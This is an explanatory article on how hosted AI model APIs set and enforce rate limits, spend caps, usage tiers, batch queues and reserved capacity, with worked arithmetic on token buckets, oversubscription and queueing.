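# Rate limits on hosted AI model APIs: how they are set, why they change, and what they do to users and to misuse

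## What a rate limit on a model API is and what it is for

A rate limit on a hosted AI model caps how much one customer may use the model in a set time. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run their models on their own computers and sell access over the internet. People use the models through a chat window, and software uses them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A bank's program might send a model thousands of customer letters overnight to sort by subject, and a fraudster's might use the same API to write thousands of scam messages. Providers limit the number of requests and the amount of text each customer may put through, and they adjust these limits as demand and their supply of computers change.

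### What happens when a program calls a model

The program's request contains the name of a model, the text for it to process, and a secret string called the API key. The provider uses the key to identify the organisation making the request, which is the company, team or individual that opened the account and pays for it. If the organisation has room left under its limits, the provider's software splits the text into tokens, and the model processes them and generates its answer as more tokens. The provider then sends back the answer with counts of the input and output tokens.

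Models read and write text in units called tokens. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Input tokens are the ones the customer sends, and output tokens are the ones the model generates. The two can have different prices. Many recent models also generate "reasoning" tokens before the visible answer. These don't appear in the answer, but the customer pays for them as output, so a one-line reply can use far more tokens than its length suggests.

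According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, most of its API customers buy credit in advance and are not charged for failed requests. Failed requests can still count toward a rate limit. OpenAI counts them toward its per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending a refused request only prolongs its wait.

When the organisation reaches its rate limit, the provider's server returns a short error message with the code 429 instead of an answer. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, defined this code for the whole web as the reply to a user who has sent too many requests in a given time. The server may include a "Retry-After" header that gives the length of the wait. Their example is a website that permits each logged-in user 50 requests an hour. They deliberately left open how a server identifies users and counts requests.

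OpenAI and Anthropic apply rate limits to each organisation, not each person, so colleagues who share an account share its limits, and one person's runaway script can lock out the rest of the team. A person who opens two accounts gets two separate limits, unless the provider notices the connection.

Providers count tokens as well as requests, because one request may hold a single question and another a whole book. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate limits on requests per minute (RPM), input tokens per minute (ITPM), which the customer sends, and output tokens per minute (OTPM), which the model generates. OpenAI uses RPM and a combined limit on tokens per minute (TPM), and for some purposes counts by the day. A customer is restricted by whichever limit they reach first. In OpenAI's example, a customer with limits of 20 RPM and 150,000 TPM who sends 20 requests of 100 tokens each has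 used all of the minute's requests but few of its tokens.

Real limits are much larger. The lowest standard limits that Anthropic publishes for Claude Opus 5.5, one of its current models, are 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute. A program that sent all 4,000 requests could use an average of 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens on each, roughly a page of text in and a short paragraph out. A user who sends long documents will reach a token limit well before the request limit. The output limit is about 300,000 words a minute by OpenAI's rule of thumb, or about three long novels.

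### Four things that are easily confused

People who complain of "hitting the limit" may mean any of four things.

| | What it bounds | What the customer sees | When access returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | One organisation's requests or tokens per minute or day | A 429 error, usually with a waiting time | After a short wait, longer for daily limits |
| Spend cap | One organisation's charges in a month | Usually a 429 error | Next month, or when someone raises the cap |
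| Overload | Nothing set in advance; total traffic exceeds what the machines can serve | A 503 error (OpenAI) or 529 error (Anthropic) | When traffic eases |
| Subscription allowance | One subscriber's use of the provider's own apps over hours or a week | A notice in the app | When the period resets, or when the subscriber buys more |

The spend cap is the easiest to mistake for a rate limit, since both usually produce the same error number, 429. Anthropic also gives both the same error type, but a refusal at the monthly cap has a more specific code and no waiting time, and every retry fails until the next month begins or the customer moves to a higher usage tier. At OpenAI, a 429 can mean that the organisation sent requests too fast, ran out of prepaid credit, reached a monthly ceiling set by OpenAI, or reached one that the customer set for the organisation or a single project. OpenAI's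 *Spend limits* also distinguishes a hard limit, which stops traffic, from a spend alert, which only sends a notice. A count of 429 errors is therefore weak evidence about rate limits without the codes that came with them.

A rate limit restricts how fast a customer can use a model, while a spend cap restricts the total bill, which can matter more for a small customer. Anthropic caps organisations on its lowest standard usage tier (a class of customer with limits of its own) at $500 a month. An organisation that ran Claude Opus 5.5 at its full rate of 400,000 output tokens a minute would generate about 17 billion tokens in thirty days. The $500 would cover that only if a million tokens cost less than three cents, far below the price of a leading model, so the organisation would reach its spend cap long before the month ended.

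A customer who stays within every rate limit can still receive an error because the API as a whole is overloaded. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* reserves the number 529 for this temporary condition. Anthropic's limits are maximums and don't guarantee a minimum, so an organisation with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute may send that many, but the capacity to process them may not be available. On some parts of its API, OpenAI used to return the same 503 "slow down" error both when a customer's traffic rose too quickly and when the model was overloaded. It now returns a 429 for the rise in traffic and a 503 for overload.

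### Why subscriptions matter to API limits

A subscriber pays a flat monthly price for a usage allowance, while an API customer pays for each token. Anthropic's paid plans have a five-hour limit, which starts with the subscriber's first message, and a weekly limit, which resets at a fixed time. The chat website, the desktop app and Claude Code, a tool for programmers, all draw on the same allowance. How quickly it runs out depends on the model, the length of the conversation and how much effort the user asks the model to use. Anthropic exempts verified accounts on its Ultra plan from the five-hour limit, and it reserves the right to change any of these terms to manage capacity. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* describes similar five-hour and weekly windows for Codex, the company's coding agent, which shares one allowance with several other OpenAI products.

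Subscriptions and APIs are separate products with separate bills, but they now overlap. Anthropic's Max, Ultra and Team plans include some monthly API credit, which subscribers cannot spend in the Claude apps. The same tool can also run on either a subscription or an API account. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* explains how a programmer can switch Codex from the plan's allowance to an API key, at API rates, by changing one line in a settings file.

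The two products also compete for the same hardware, which matters more for the limits themselves. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had secured all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. On the same day it doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code on most paid plans and raised API rate limits for its Opus models "considerably". The company said the new capacity made both increases possible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more explicit about the competition in August 2025, when the launch of GPT-5 had pushed up demand. According to The Stack, he said OpenAI would first give paying ChatGPT users more total usage than they had before the launch, and then serve API customers up to the capacity already allocated and promised to them.

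Subscriptions also use more hardware than their share of revenue suggests. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, put subscriptions at about 10% of Anthropic's revenue. They argue that providers subsidise these plans so heavily that the plans can still have a large effect on revenue per megawatt of computing. The figures are rough and come from the analysts' own model, but the direction of the effect is plausible because subscribers who have paid a flat fee have good reason to use their whole allowance. Subscriber usage may therefore lead to changes in API limits, and API usage may lead to changes in subscription limits.

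### What the limits are for

OpenAI gives three reasons for rate limits. A malicious customer could flood the API to disrupt it, a single customer making too many requests could slow the service for everyone else, and a sharp rise in total traffic could strain the servers. Anthropic similarly cites misuse, capacity and the fair distribution of resources, and also wants to keep customers from overspending by accident.

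"Abuse" here covers both attacks on the service and harmful uses of the model. OpenAI's example, the flood of requests, is an attack on the service, and a cap on the number of requests directly addresses it, whatever they contain. Someone who uses a model to write malware or scam messages harms people outside the service, and may do so while paying every bill on time and sending a normal amount of traffic. A cap can slow that person down, but it restricts harmful and legitimate requests alike.

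OpenAI comes closer to this second sense in its advice to developers who build on its API. It suggests that they limit each of their users by the day, week or month to protect against "automated and high-volume misuse", with a hard stop or human review for anyone who exceeds the limit. It also suggests that they consider reserving bulk processing and automated social media posting for trusted customers. Similarly, Anthropic may start new customer organisations below its standard limits as part of its defence against fraud and abuse, and it raises their limits automatically as they build up a history.

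A published number does not reveal which of these purposes fixed it, and the purposes can call for quite different numbers.

A rate limit meant to manage load should vary with the time of day. Until May 2026, for example, Anthropic lowered the Claude Code limits of some subscribers at peak hours. This makes sense when machines are scarce in the afternoon and idle at night, but it would be a poor way to stop fraud, because fraudsters can work at night.

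How much of a model's capacity one customer can fairly use depends on how much the others are using. If a hundred customers share a model and only two are sending requests, each of the two could use half the machines without depriving anyone, and a limit that existed only for fairness would allow that.

A rate limit meant to prevent abuse should depend on who the customer is. A day-old account with an unverified owner warrants a low limit even when half the machines are idle, while an established company may warrant a high one even on a busy day.

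Finally, accidental overspending is a problem for the customer more than the provider. A developer whose script gets stuck in a loop overnight wants a limit in dollars, set near the usual monthly bill, even if the provider could easily serve the traffic and would profit from it.

### The central trade-off

A rate limit high enough for an honest customer with a heavy workload also lets a dishonest customer use the API just as heavily, if they can pass for an honest one. A lower limit slows the dishonest customer but blocks some of the honest customer's work, while a higher limit makes the provider rely more on the classifiers, human reviewers and account bans that act on the traffic it lets through.

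The evidence on how sharp this trade-off is in practice is uneven. Providers' published rules state what a customer may do, but not how many customers come near the limit. Arithmetic on computing capacity can rule out limits too high for any plausible stock of machines to serve, though outside estimates of capacity have wide margins of error. Experiments on serving systems can isolate the effect of a single rule, but only on traffic that the researchers chose. The dated record of limit changes shows what providers did and when, while the provider's own explanation is often the only evidence of why. Observations of users show how people respond to a tighter or looser limit, but overrepresent those who complain in public or whose usage somebody happened to measure. Reports of misuse are the most direct evidence about dishonest customers, though they cover only the cases that somebody caught.

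## How providers' published rules set and enforce limits

Whether a customer with a limit of 60 requests per minute can send all 60 in the first second depends on how the provider's software counts them. Anthropic uses a "token bucket", which refills each customer's allowance continuously instead of renewing it at the start of every minute. The "tokens" in the name are units of allowance, each of which can represent a request or a token of text.

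### The token bucket step by step

The method needs a refill rate, r, and a maximum balance, B. A customer who has a balance of b and sends nothing for t seconds then has a balance of

min(B, b + rt)

so the balance grows by r each second until it reaches B, and then stays there. When a request arrives, the software works out its cost, c. If the balance is at least c, the request passes and the software subtracts c. If the balance is lower, the customer gets a 429 error.

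Suppose a customer has a limit of 600,000 input tokens per minute, enforced with a bucket that refills at 10,000 tokens per second and holds at most 100,000. The customer starts with a full bucket and sends four requests of 30,000 tokens each at the same moment.

| Time | What happens | Balance before | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Three requests pass | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0 seconds | The fourth request fails, 20,000 short | 10,000 | 10,000 |
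| 2 seconds | The customer resends it, and it passes | 30,000 | 0 |
| 12 seconds | The customer has sent nothing more | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 60 seconds | The customer has still sent nothing more | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The last 48 seconds of inactivity add nothing to the customer's allowance, because the bucket is already full. Over any period of t seconds, a customer can send at most B + rt tokens, which in this example is 700,000 in a minute, a sixth more than the nominal limit. If B were a whole minute's allowance, a customer with a full bucket could send 600,000 tokens at once and another 600,000 over the next minute, twice the nominal limit. Lowering B protects the machines from bursts but makes the limit less suitable for customers whose work arrives in clumps.

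Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests per minute as one request per second. In the terms above, r is one request per second and B is one request. A program that sends ten requests at once would then get one answer and nine refusals, even though ten is far below sixty. This strictness makes sense for the provider because its machines have to handle requests as they arrive. Sixty requests in one second load the machines as heavily during that second as a steady 3,600 a minute would. Anthropic does not publish B, so customers can find the largest safe burst only by trial.

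Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, instead keeps a running total of tokens for each deployment (a copy of a model that the customer sets up with its own share of the limit) and resets it every minute. This is easier to follow, but a customer can use the full allowance in the last second of one minute and again in the first second of the next, getting two minutes' worth of tokens through in two seconds. Microsoft partly prevents this with a separate limit on requests, which it checks over periods of one or ten seconds. With one-second checks, a deployment with a limit of 600 requests per minute accepts no more than ten in any second.

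### What counts toward a limit

Anthropic doesn't count text toward its input limit when a request reads that text from a cache. Providers let customers cache text, which means storing the results of the model's work on it so that later requests beginning with the same text can reuse them. If a customer-service program caches twenty pages of company policy that it sends with every question, Anthropic counts those pages toward the limit only when it first stores them.

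A customer with an input limit of L tokens per minute who draws a share h of their input from the cache can send L/(1 − h) tokens per minute in total. In Anthropic's example, a limit of 2 million and a cache rate of 80% allow 10 million input tokens per minute, of which 8 million come from the cache. At 95%, the same limit would allow 40 million. A coding agent that resends a long conversation at every step can come close to such cache rates, but a customer who sends a new document each time gets no benefit. One customer may therefore be able to send many times more text than another with the same published limit.

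Output is harder to count because nobody knows an answer's length until the model has finished it. Customers can cap the length with a setting usually called max_tokens. Anthropic ignores this setting for its rate limits and counts output tokens as the model generates them. OpenAI instead counts the larger of max_tokens and an estimate based on the number of characters in the request. An OpenAI customer who sets a high maximum can therefore reach the limit while receiving only short answers, so OpenAI advises customers to set max_tokens close to the length they expect.

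Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS first deducts the input tokens plus max_tokens, the request's limit on output length, from the customer's quota. Once it knows the actual output length, it corrects the deduction, counting each output token multiplied by a weight called the burndown rate. The weight is 10 for Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI GPT-5.6 models, 15 for version 4.8 of Claude, 5 for older Claude models, and 1 for most other models. The weights do not affect the bill, so a request to an older Claude model with 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens uses 1,500 tokens of quota, but the customer pays for 1,100.

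AWS gives an example request with 8,000 input tokens, half of them from the cache, and an answer of 1,000 tokens, at an output weight of 5. To show how the providers differ, the table applies each one's published rule to that request, first with max_tokens set to 32,000 and then to 1,250.

| Provider | Tokens counted, max_tokens 32,000 | Tokens counted, max_tokens 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4,000 input and 1,000 output, against separate limits | The same |
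| OpenAI | 32,000 | About 8,000 |
| Microsoft | About 40,000 | About 9,250 |
| AWS | 36,000 at first, 9,000 after correction | 5,250 at first, 9,000 after correction |

A limit of a million tokens per minute can therefore allow very different amounts of work at different companies. The amount can also depend on one setting in the customer's own program. An AWS customer with a quota of 360,000 tokens per minute could start ten of these requests at once with the higher setting and 68 with the lower one.

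### Usage tiers and current limits

Anthropic sorts API customers into five tiers: Evaluation, Start, Build, Scale and Custom. New organisations may begin in Evaluation, where limits are lower than in Start, and customers in the Custom tier arrange their limits with Anthropic's staff. The published figures for two of its current models show how the middle tiers compare.

| Tier | Monthly spend cap | RPM for each model | ITPM, Fable 5.2 | ITPM, Opus 5.5 | OTPM, Fable 5.2 | OTPM, Opus 5.5 |
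|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 0.5 million | 2 million | 0.1 million | 0.4 million |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 million | 5 million | 0.3 million | 1 million |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4 million | 10 million | 0.8 million | 2 million |

Promotion from Start to Scale raises a customer's monthly spend cap 400-fold but raises the token rate limits for Opus 5.5 only fivefold.

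Fable 5.2 has the same request limits as Opus 5.5, but its token limits are only a quarter as high in the Start tier and 40% as high in the Scale tier. Anthropic's documentation does not explain why. Fable may need more computing per token, Anthropic may want to move more carefully with its most capable public model, or demand for it may be unusually high. A difference in computing per token alone would more naturally produce the same ratio in every tier, but Anthropic may also be giving its larger customers more of a scarce model, which would narrow the gap.

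OpenAI's paid tiers are called Build, Launch and Grow. Build is the lowest of these, but Anthropic uses the same name for its middle standard tier. OpenAI also has a free tier, with a ceiling of $100 a month. OpenAI's token limits count input and output together. Its Astra, Sol and Terra lines are larger models, and Luna is its cheapest current line.

| Tier | Total credit bought | Monthly ceiling | TPM for Astra, Sol and Terra | TPM for Luna |
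|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | $500 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 | 4,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Grow | $500 | $200,000 | 40,000,000 | 180,000,000 |

Few customers could afford to run at the Grow limit for long. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a price of $4 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol in a faster, more expensive mode. At that price, 40 million input tokens a minute would cost $160 a minute, and the customer would reach the $200,000 ceiling in about 21 hours.

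The companies differ more in how a customer moves up. OpenAI promotes an organisation automatically once its total credit purchases reach the threshold, with no listed waiting period. Anthropic bases promotion on usage history and the account's standing. Its *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* states that no deposit or purchase moves a customer up, though an organisation linked to a Team subscription for its monthly API credit starts no lower than Build. Customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones.

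In July 2026, customers of Google's Gemini API for developers reached Tier 2 after paying $100 and waiting three days from their first payment, and Tier 3 after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days. Google reserved the right to refuse an upgrade after a review.

These conditions matter for misuse at least as much as the limits do. A fraudster with a stolen credit card can meet a spending threshold in minutes but must still wait out a 30-day requirement, and the card's owner may well notice the charges in that time. An honest start-up that needs a high limit next week has to wait just as long. Identity checks could distinguish the two sooner.

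### Limits on sudden growth

A customer well below their rate limit can still get a 429 error if their traffic rises too fast. Anthropic calls the rule behind this a ramp limit. It takes the organisation's highest use of the model in any recent minute, adds a fixed step, and allows that much in the next minute. The result never falls below a starting amount and never exceeds the ordinary rate limit:

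ramp limit = min(rate limit, max(starting amount, recent peak + step))

The ramp limit's starting amount and step vary by model. If the starting amount were 200,000 input tokens and the step 100,000, an idle customer with a limit of 2 million could send 200,000 in the first minute and 300,000 in the second, and would reach the full limit after 18 minutes. Anthropic applies the ramp limit to input and output separately and leaves cached text out here too. The ramp limit falls again after a period of low use, so a company that runs one large job each night may have to ramp up every time.

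As a rule of thumb, OpenAI says customers whose traffic has reached 1 million input tokens per minute should raise it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, growing from 1 million to the Grow tier's 40 million would take ten steps, or about two and a half hours. OpenAI adds that the exact point at which it refuses requests varies with the model and the traffic.

A provider can also slow excess requests instead of refusing them. In Fast mode, the quicker service mentioned above, OpenAI may process some of the excess at ordinary speed and price. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says this happens only in rare cases, when the customer's traffic is climbing too quickly and the mode's performance has already worsened. The company says the rule is meant to keep performance consistent for all customers.

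Ramp limits may also slow someone who steals the API key of a little-used account, because the thief cannot use the account's full limit immediately. Neither company gives this as a reason for the rule, and a thief who increased usage gradually would be delayed by only minutes or hours.

### Limits that several models share, and limits that add up

At Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 share one rate limit, and Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 share another, so a customer can't get more capacity by splitting work among the models in a group. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 each have their own limit. OpenAI also groups some models under shared limits, which customers can see on their account pages.

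Anthropic's public table for the Start tier has ten rows, each with a separate limit. These limits add up, so a customer who spread their traffic over all ten could send 17 million uncached input tokens per minute, more than eight times the limit for Opus 5.5 alone. Few honest programs need ten models at once, and such a customer would soon reach the $500 cap. But someone who can use any competent model has a much higher effective limit than any single row shows.

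Customers can also reach the same model through different sellers. AWS runs two access points for Bedrock, and traffic to one does not count against the other's quota, even for the same model. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* covers another product, Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic manages the limits. Microsoft has traditionally given each customer a separate quota in every region where a model is available. A customer with a quota of 5 million tokens per minute could therefore multiply it by using several regions. For some models released in 2026, Microsoft prevents this by tracking one quota across all regions.

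An organisation can also divide its own limit. Anthropic's customers can cap each workspace, a subdivision of their account, so that one team's experiment does not use up the limit and interrupt service to paying users. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens per minute caps one workspace at 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. OpenAI allows similar limits for each project.

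### Batch queues

Many large jobs do not need an immediate answer. A company that wants to sort a million old emails by subject can submit them together and collect the results the next day. OpenAI's *Batch API* describes such a service, which costs half the normal price and returns results within 24 hours. Providers can run these jobs when their machines would otherwise be idle, so they can set looser limits on them.

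Batch limits mostly cap how much work is waiting, not how fast it arrives. Anthropic allows 200,000 batch requests in the queue at the Start tier, 300,000 at Build and 500,000 at Scale, counted across all models. OpenAI counts the input tokens waiting for each model. With both providers, customers can add more work as earlier work finishes. Under the same published limit, a customer whose jobs finish in an hour can therefore process far more in a day than one whose jobs take the full 24 hours.

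Google's batch limits rose steeply with the customer's tier. In July 2026, Tier 1 customers could queue 5 million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Tier 2 customers 500 million, and Tier 3 customers 1 billion. Customers could move from Tier 1 to Tier 2 after paying $100 and waiting three days. In March 2026, Microsoft set its batch limits by type of customer. Large companies on enterprise agreements could queue 5 billion tokens for GPT-5, ordinary customers 200 million, and customers who paid monthly by credit card 50 million.

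Anthropic exempts batches from its ramp limits. Users whose bulk work can wait, whether it is legitimate or not, can therefore easily avoid the per-minute limits by submitting it as batches. Controls aimed at bulk misuse have to cover the batch queue as well.

### Faster service and reserved capacity

One of the two main ways providers sell better service is to charge more per token for quicker or more reliable answers, with no commitment. OpenAI counts Fast mode traffic toward the customer's ordinary rate limits, so the higher price doesn't buy extra volume. Anthropic gives its own fast mode a separate limit. Google sets the default limit for priority requests at 0.3 times the standard limit and also counts those requests toward the standard limit.

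The other form is reserved capacity, where the customer pays in advance for a set amount of throughput. A reservation comes much closer to guaranteeing throughput than an ordinary rate limit, which only caps it. AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* describes reservations of one or three months, with a minimum of 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens per minute. AWS aims to have reserved capacity available 99.5% of the time, and it sends traffic above the reserved amount to its standard service.

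OpenAI has changed the unit in which it sells reserved capacity. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, which now covers only models older than GPT-5.6, customers buy a number of input and output tokens per minute for one version of a model, for at least 30 days. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* sells capacity in dollars per minute. A customer who reserves $2 per minute and uses $2.75 in some minute pays the ordinary price for the extra 75 cents. Customers therefore don't have to predict how their traffic will divide between input, output and cached text. OpenAI adds the reservation to the customer's rate limits, so customers can pay for higher limits.

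Anthropic used to sell a similar product, the Priority Tier. Anthropic's *Service tiers* now describes it as open only to organisations with an existing commitment. Other customers who want committed capacity have to approach Anthropic's sales team. Cached text counts towards these existing commitments, though not towards the ordinary input limit. Anthropic counts each token read from the cache as a tenth of a token and each token written to it as 1.25 or 2 tokens, depending on how long it keeps the text.

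### Fixed quotas, shared pools and caps on simultaneous requests

Anthropic and OpenAI give each customer a fixed rate limit, while other large providers have chosen different approaches. These choices matter most when there are too few machines to meet demand.

| Seller | What it sets for each customer | What can happen when machines are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | A quota for each model and region | Internal limits that AWS does not publish may refuse requests |
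| Microsoft | A quota for each model, usually for each region | The customer's effective limit falls for a few hours |
| Google Cloud | A threshold for priority in a shared pool | Traffic above the threshold loses out first |
| DeepSeek | A number of simultaneous requests | Requests wait, for up to ten minutes |

Bedrock's main access point has the most conventional system. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* lists each model's quotas for tokens per minute and per day. The default daily quota is the per-minute quota multiplied by the 1,440 minutes in a day, so it only matters where AWS has set it lower. New accounts may start with reduced quotas. AWS prioritizes increases for customers who already use up their existing quota, "due to overwhelming demand", and Microsoft has a similar policy. This keeps customers from holding quota they don't need, but it can make it harder for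 a company to get an increase before a product launch that it expects to raise its traffic sharply.

Microsoft also starts from fixed quotas. A customer with a quota of 240,000 tokens per minute for a model in one region can give it all to one deployment or split it among several. But ordinary customers share a pool of machines, and when demand nears the pool's capacity, Microsoft temporarily lowers some deployments' limits. The customer's settings still show the old limit, while the information attached to each response shows the lower one. Microsoft says many customers misread refusals caused by these lower limits and ask for more quota, which does not help.

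Google Cloud, Google's service for businesses, departs furthest from fixed quotas. It assigns each organisation a threshold based on its spending over the past 30 days. For the larger Gemini models, the threshold runs from 500,000 tokens per minute for customers who spend $10 to $250 to 10 million for those who spend more than $50,000. Customers may exceed their threshold whenever the shared pool of capacity has room. When demand is high, Google first refuses traffic above customers' thresholds, and then traffic within them can suffer too. A 429 error therefore means that the pool is crowded, not that the customer has used up an allowance. When Google measures usage against the threshold, it weights output by model and counts cached text at a reduced rate.

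The pool lets a customer use machines that a fixed quota would leave idle, but the customer cannot know in advance how much capacity they will get. In June 2026 Google Cloud called the thresholds a "predictable performance floor", but it now says that throughput is not assured even below them. Experiments can partly answer whether a shared pool treats customers better than fixed quotas, and researchers have tested several ways of dividing a pool fairly.

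DeepSeek, a Chinese company, limits how many requests a customer may have in progress at once. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* sets the limit at 2,500 for its flash model and 500 for v4-pro. Each request counts from when the customer sends it until the answer is complete. The company lists no per-minute limit, and it offers higher caps at no extra charge to customers whose business needs them. Willison (2025) noted with surprise that in January 2025 DeepSeek told customers it set no rate limit.

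Under such a cap, the number of requests per minute depends on how long each one takes:

requests per minute = simultaneous requests × 60 ÷ seconds per request

Under a cap of 500 simultaneous requests, a customer can complete 6,000 requests a minute if each takes five seconds, and 1,000 if each takes thirty. If each takes seven and a half seconds, the cap allows 4,000 a minute, the same as Anthropic's limit. DeepInfra, which hosts other companies' models, also caps simultaneous requests, at a default of 200 per model. When the machines are busy and answers slow down, this kind of cap automatically reduces how many requests each customer can send. Long answers also reduce that number, because each occupies a place for longer. The drawback is that customers cannot plan around a steady rate.

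Google's API for developers also limits how quickly some customers can spend money. In July 2026 it limited some Tier 1 customers to $10 in any ten minutes, and some Tier 2 and Tier 3 customers to $200, in addition to its limits on requests and tokens. Because the limit is in dollars, it allows less use of more expensive models. It also gives the owner of a runaway program some time to react, since a Tier 1 customer under this limit needs more than four hours to reach the monthly cap of $250.

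### What published rules cannot show

Published tables give default limits, but the limits on a particular account may differ. Google shows the actual figures for its developer API only to customers who log in, and warns that they are "not guaranteed". AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* acknowledges that the newer of Bedrock's two access points also has limits that customers cannot look up. Anthropic's public tables omit the Evaluation tier, where many new organisations begin, and start at the Start tier. An outsider would need the missing figures to work out how much a fraudster could do on the first day of an account.

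The largest customers have private terms. Anthropic's Custom tier has no published limits and no monthly spend cap. In May 2026 OpenAI began offering one-, two- and three-year contracts for guaranteed computing capacity. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI Turns AI’s Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering*, reported that customers could request more than a billion tokens per minute. That is at least 25 times the Grow tier's limit for OpenAI's larger models. If even a few customers have contracts that large, the published tiers may account for only a small part of a provider's traffic.

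The tables also don't include reasons for the limits. OpenAI gives Grow customers more than four times as many tokens per minute for Luna as for its larger models, which makes sense if smaller models need less computing per token. But in every tier, Anthropic's limits for Haiku 5.5, one of its small, cheap models, are identical to those for the larger Opus 5.5. If hardware alone determined the limits, Haiku's should be higher. Anthropic may have chosen round figures that most customers never reach, or set the limits to reduce fraud or overspending.

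## How computing capacity bounds the limits

Hardware bounds how much all customers together can use at once, though it does not determine any one customer's limit. That bound depends on how many tokens a machine can process per minute, which varies with the requests customers send.

### Why providers count capacity in tokens

Token counts measure the use of computing capacity better than request counts do, because requests vary widely in length. But the computation required per token also varies, as *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao et al., 2024) explains.

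A model handles each request in two stages. It first processes the input tokens, which the chip can do in parallel because they are all available from the start. It then generates the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For every output token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the billions of numbers fixed in training, from memory. If it did this for only one customer, it would spend most of its time fetching parameters and very little calculating.

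Providers get around this by batching. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to generate the next token for many requests, which may come from different customers. In the most common version, continuous batching, the software checks for finished requests after every step and replaces them with requests from the queue.

Memory limits how many requests fit in a batch. While the model works on a request, the chip keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for every token so far, to avoid recomputing them at each step. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026) found in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* that an Nvidia A100, an older chip, had room for the results of about 131,000 tokens when running a small model.

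Suppose every request on that chip has 800 tokens of input and 800 of output. A request holds 800 tokens in memory when its answer begins and 1,600 when it ends, or 1,200 on average, so about 109 requests fit at once and each step produces about 109 output tokens. If customers double both lengths, only about 55 requests fit, and the same chip produces about 55 tokens in a step that takes the same time. In tests, Nie and colleagues measured about 3.4 completed requests a second when input and output each averaged about 800 tokens, and only 0.61 a second on a set of questions about long documents.

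### The basic constraint

Let *L* be a customer's rate limit and *u* the share of it that the customer is using in the busiest minute. If *C* is the provider's capacity and *m* the fraction it keeps free as a margin, then over all *n* customers

L₁u₁ + L₂u₂ + … + Lₙuₙ ≤ (1 − m)C

Customers' limits can add up to far more than *C*, as long as most customers leave most of their limits unused when demand peaks. Granting limits on this basis is called oversubscription.

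A hypothetical provider has 10,000 customers, each with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute, so the limits add up to 20 billion tokens per minute. If its machines can process only 1 billion, the provider can meet peak demand only if customers use an average of no more than 5% of their limits. If it keeps 20% of that capacity in reserve, the average can be no more than 4%, or 80,000 tokens per minute per customer.

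Whether that is safe depends on how many customers there are and how closely their usage rises and falls together. Suppose each customer is either idle or running at the full limit, and is running 4% of the time, independently of the others. On average 400 customers are active, and the provider runs out of capacity when more than 500 are. This would happen by chance in less than one minute in a million. Suppose instead that the same provider has 100 customers with limits of 200 million each. The limits still add up to 20 billion and average use is still 4%, but six active customers are now enough to exceed capacity. This happens about 21% of the time. A provider can therefore oversubscribe many small customers much more safely than a few large ones, which may be one reason the largest have private contracts for reserved capacity.

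Customers often use the API at the same times, because offices in one time zone open together and thousands of developers try a new model on the same afternoon. Ramp limits slow the rise in each customer's use, which gives the provider time to move machines. Spend caps help less. A cap of $500 a month keeps a customer's average use very low, but 10,000 customers could still spend their money in the same hour.

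Oversubscription also explains why Anthropic guarantees no minimum. To guarantee everyone 2 million tokens a minute, the provider in the example would have to own twenty times as much hardware, and nearly all of it would sit idle.

### Why waiting times climb near full use

A provider that ran its machines at 99% of capacity would leave almost none of it idle, but its customers would wait a long time. Requests arrive unevenly, so a short burst leaves a backlog, and only the spare capacity can clear it. A backlog worth one minute of work takes ten minutes to clear if new requests keep the machines 90% busy, and a hundred minutes if they keep them 99% busy.

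The simplest textbook model of a queue leads to the same pattern. It has one server, which takes requests in order of arrival, and both arrival times and job lengths are random. If ρ is the share of capacity in use, the average wait before service begins is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average job length.

| Share of capacity in use | Time to clear one minute's backlog | Average wait, in job lengths |
|---|---|---|
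| 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 80% | 5 minutes | 4 |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 99% | 100 minutes | 99 |

In a simple queueing model, going from 80% to 90% of capacity serves an eighth more traffic but more than doubles the wait. A real service has many chips, each working on many requests at once, so its queues stay short until use is closer to full. But when requests arrive faster than the service can process them, the backlog grows for as long as the excess lasts.

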